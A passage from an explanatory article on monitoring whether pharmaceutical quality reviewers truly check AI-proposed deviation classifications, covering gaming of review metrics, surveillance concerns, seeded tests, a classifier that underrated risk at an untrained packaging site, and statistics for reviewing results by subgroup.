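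The study can't be used to set a threshold for quality reviewers, though. The participants' average age was 22, and each pattern came from only one or two of the three tasks. The pausing pattern was based on nine people. The researchers also gave every segment of a recording the overreliance score for the whole task, so the study can't show that careless behaviour in a particular minute let a particular error through.

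### Why asking reviewers isn't enough

People can't report the errors they missed, so asking reviewers whether they check is simpler than testing them but less reliable. A reviewer who misses every omission may believe there were none. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people in German-speaking countries about false statements by chatbots. Among those who used chatbots, 82% knew that such errors happen, 68% said they had met one, and 14% weren't sure whether they had. One person wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

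Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. Quality reviewers have more reason to overstate their checking, since admitting that they skipped it may mean admitting to a false record. Interviews are still useful for finding out why people skip steps. For example, a reviewer may explain that the document system takes two minutes to load, which a detection rate would not show.

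### Gaming and the objection to surveillance

Once reviewers know that managers watch a signal, some will produce it without doing the checking. The table lists the likely tricks and a way to make each one less effective.

| Signal | How a reviewer can game it | What the plant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sources opened | Open the procedure and close it again | Ask for a value that only the procedure contains |
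| Time per proposal | Leave the screen open during a phone call | Set no target time, and look only at implausibly fast decisions |
| Edits | Change a few words of the rationale | Count only changes to the class, the facts or the citation |
| Rejections | Reject a few harmless proposals each week | Have a colleague classify a sample of rejected cases afresh |
| Seeded test results | Share the answers, or take more care during the test | Use fresh cases, and spread them over several weeks |

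Rewarding staff for good numbers makes all these tricks more attractive. If a manager sets a target of two opened sources per proposal, reviewers will open two, whether or not they read them.

Staff may also object that the logs amount to surveillance. The objection has some merit, because a system that recorded every scroll and pause would monitor professionals throughout the working day, and the evidence that these records reveal poor checking is weak. Anxious reviewers might reject sound proposals to protect themselves. However, vial inspectors already take tests on which their jobs may depend, and a wrong "minor" rating can harm a patient who never agreed to rely on an unchecked tool. Being watched may also help reviewers a little. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which people searched better overall when a camera recorded them, though they still missed more targets when targets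 were rare.

The plant can answer much of the objection by judging individuals only on the seeded test, which they know about and can prepare for, and using the logs to study the process, with results grouped by screen, shift or type of deviation. If nobody opens the procedure on night shifts, the likely cause is staffing or access. Grouped logs can hide one careless person among nine careful ones, so this approach depends on everyone taking the test. Staff should know in advance what the software records, who sees it and how long the plant keeps it.

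Companies can also monitor review without watching reviewers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track defects found in AI-generated work, including their severity, the time until discovery and the kind of human review the work had received. The plant could do the same for deviations, but one wrongly classified as minor seldom comes up again, so the plant has to look for these errors. For instance, a second person could classify 20 accepted proposals a month without seeing the first decision. If reviewers miss 14 of the month's 20 errors, as they would at a 30% detection rate, a random sample of 20 accepted proposals has only about an even chance of containing at least one missed error. Over six months, the samples would contain about four, enough to show that there is a problem.

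### A classifier trained at the wrong site

Some errors escape reviewers who check every proposal properly. In his column for Pharmaceutical Online, Sachin Bhandari describes a European client whose deviation classifier underrated the risk of events at a packaging site. The tool read the incident description, asked the person reporting it a few questions, and proposed a risk class and content for the corrective and preventive action.

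During a periodic review, Bhandari and the client sorted the results by site. The model had always rated one site's deviations medium or low, though some should have been high. Its training data came from a sterile manufacturing site and included none from this one, so it gave low or, at most, medium ratings when the words it relied on were missing.

No deviation from the site was ever classed as high, a warning sign that reviewers couldn't see in any single record. A seeded test would have caught the problem only if it had included packaging cases with the class set too low. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that people can't detect the rates and patterns of AI agents' errors by reviewing outputs.

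### Reviewing results by subgroup

The arithmetic behind the seeded test also shows how long such a pattern takes to detect. If staff at a packaging site rated 10% of deviations as high before the tool arrived, and the tool and its reviewers did the same, the chance of 29 deviations in a row without a high rating would be 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. At ten deviations a month, three months without a high rating is therefore a reasonable warning. After 60 deviations without one, the chance is about 0.2%, too low for coincidence to be a sensible explanation.

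Rarer classes need more data. If 2% of deviations are normally critical, the probability of seeing none by chance falls below 5% only after 149 deviations. The plant can use this calculation to decide how often to hold the review. At a site with ten deviations a month, a quarterly review suits a class with an expected share of 10%, but a 2% class would need more than a year of data, so someone should read a sample of the files instead.

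Judging whether the tool's results are normal requires a baseline from before the tool was introduced, broken down by site and deviation class. A plant that has used AI since it opened could instead have several people classify a sample of deviations without the tool. The baseline also has to be accurate. If staff at a packaging site had always underrated its deviations, the results of a tool that underrated them too would look normal.

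Draft Annex 22 lists subgroups for testing models, including the decision, the site or equipment, the material or product, and the type and severity of defect. For the periodic review, the plant should add the tool version and the procedure revision to this list. When revision 7 took effect, for example, the share of pressure losses rated "minor" should have fallen. If it stayed level in the weeks after 4 September, the tool was probably still using revision 6, and the reviewers were probably accepting what it proposed.

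More subgroups also mean more false alarms. With 20 subgroups and a 5% threshold, the plant should expect about one alarm per review even if nothing is wrong. So after an alarm, someone should classify a sample of the files afresh, and the plant should use only that result to decide whether to correct the tool. Comparing shares also misses errors that cancel out. If the tool wrongly rates five deviations "minor" and five others "major", the totals don't change, and only the seeded test or a second reading of the files can reveal the errors.

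Input monitoring could have stopped the packaging error sooner. The draft annex would have companies check regularly that incoming data still match the model's intended use, and a report from a site missing from the training data fails that check on the first day. Change control, which Bhandari's client tightened, covers planned moves to a new site. The subgroup review is still needed for changes that nobody registers, such as a new product on an old line or a shift leader who describes incidents in different words.
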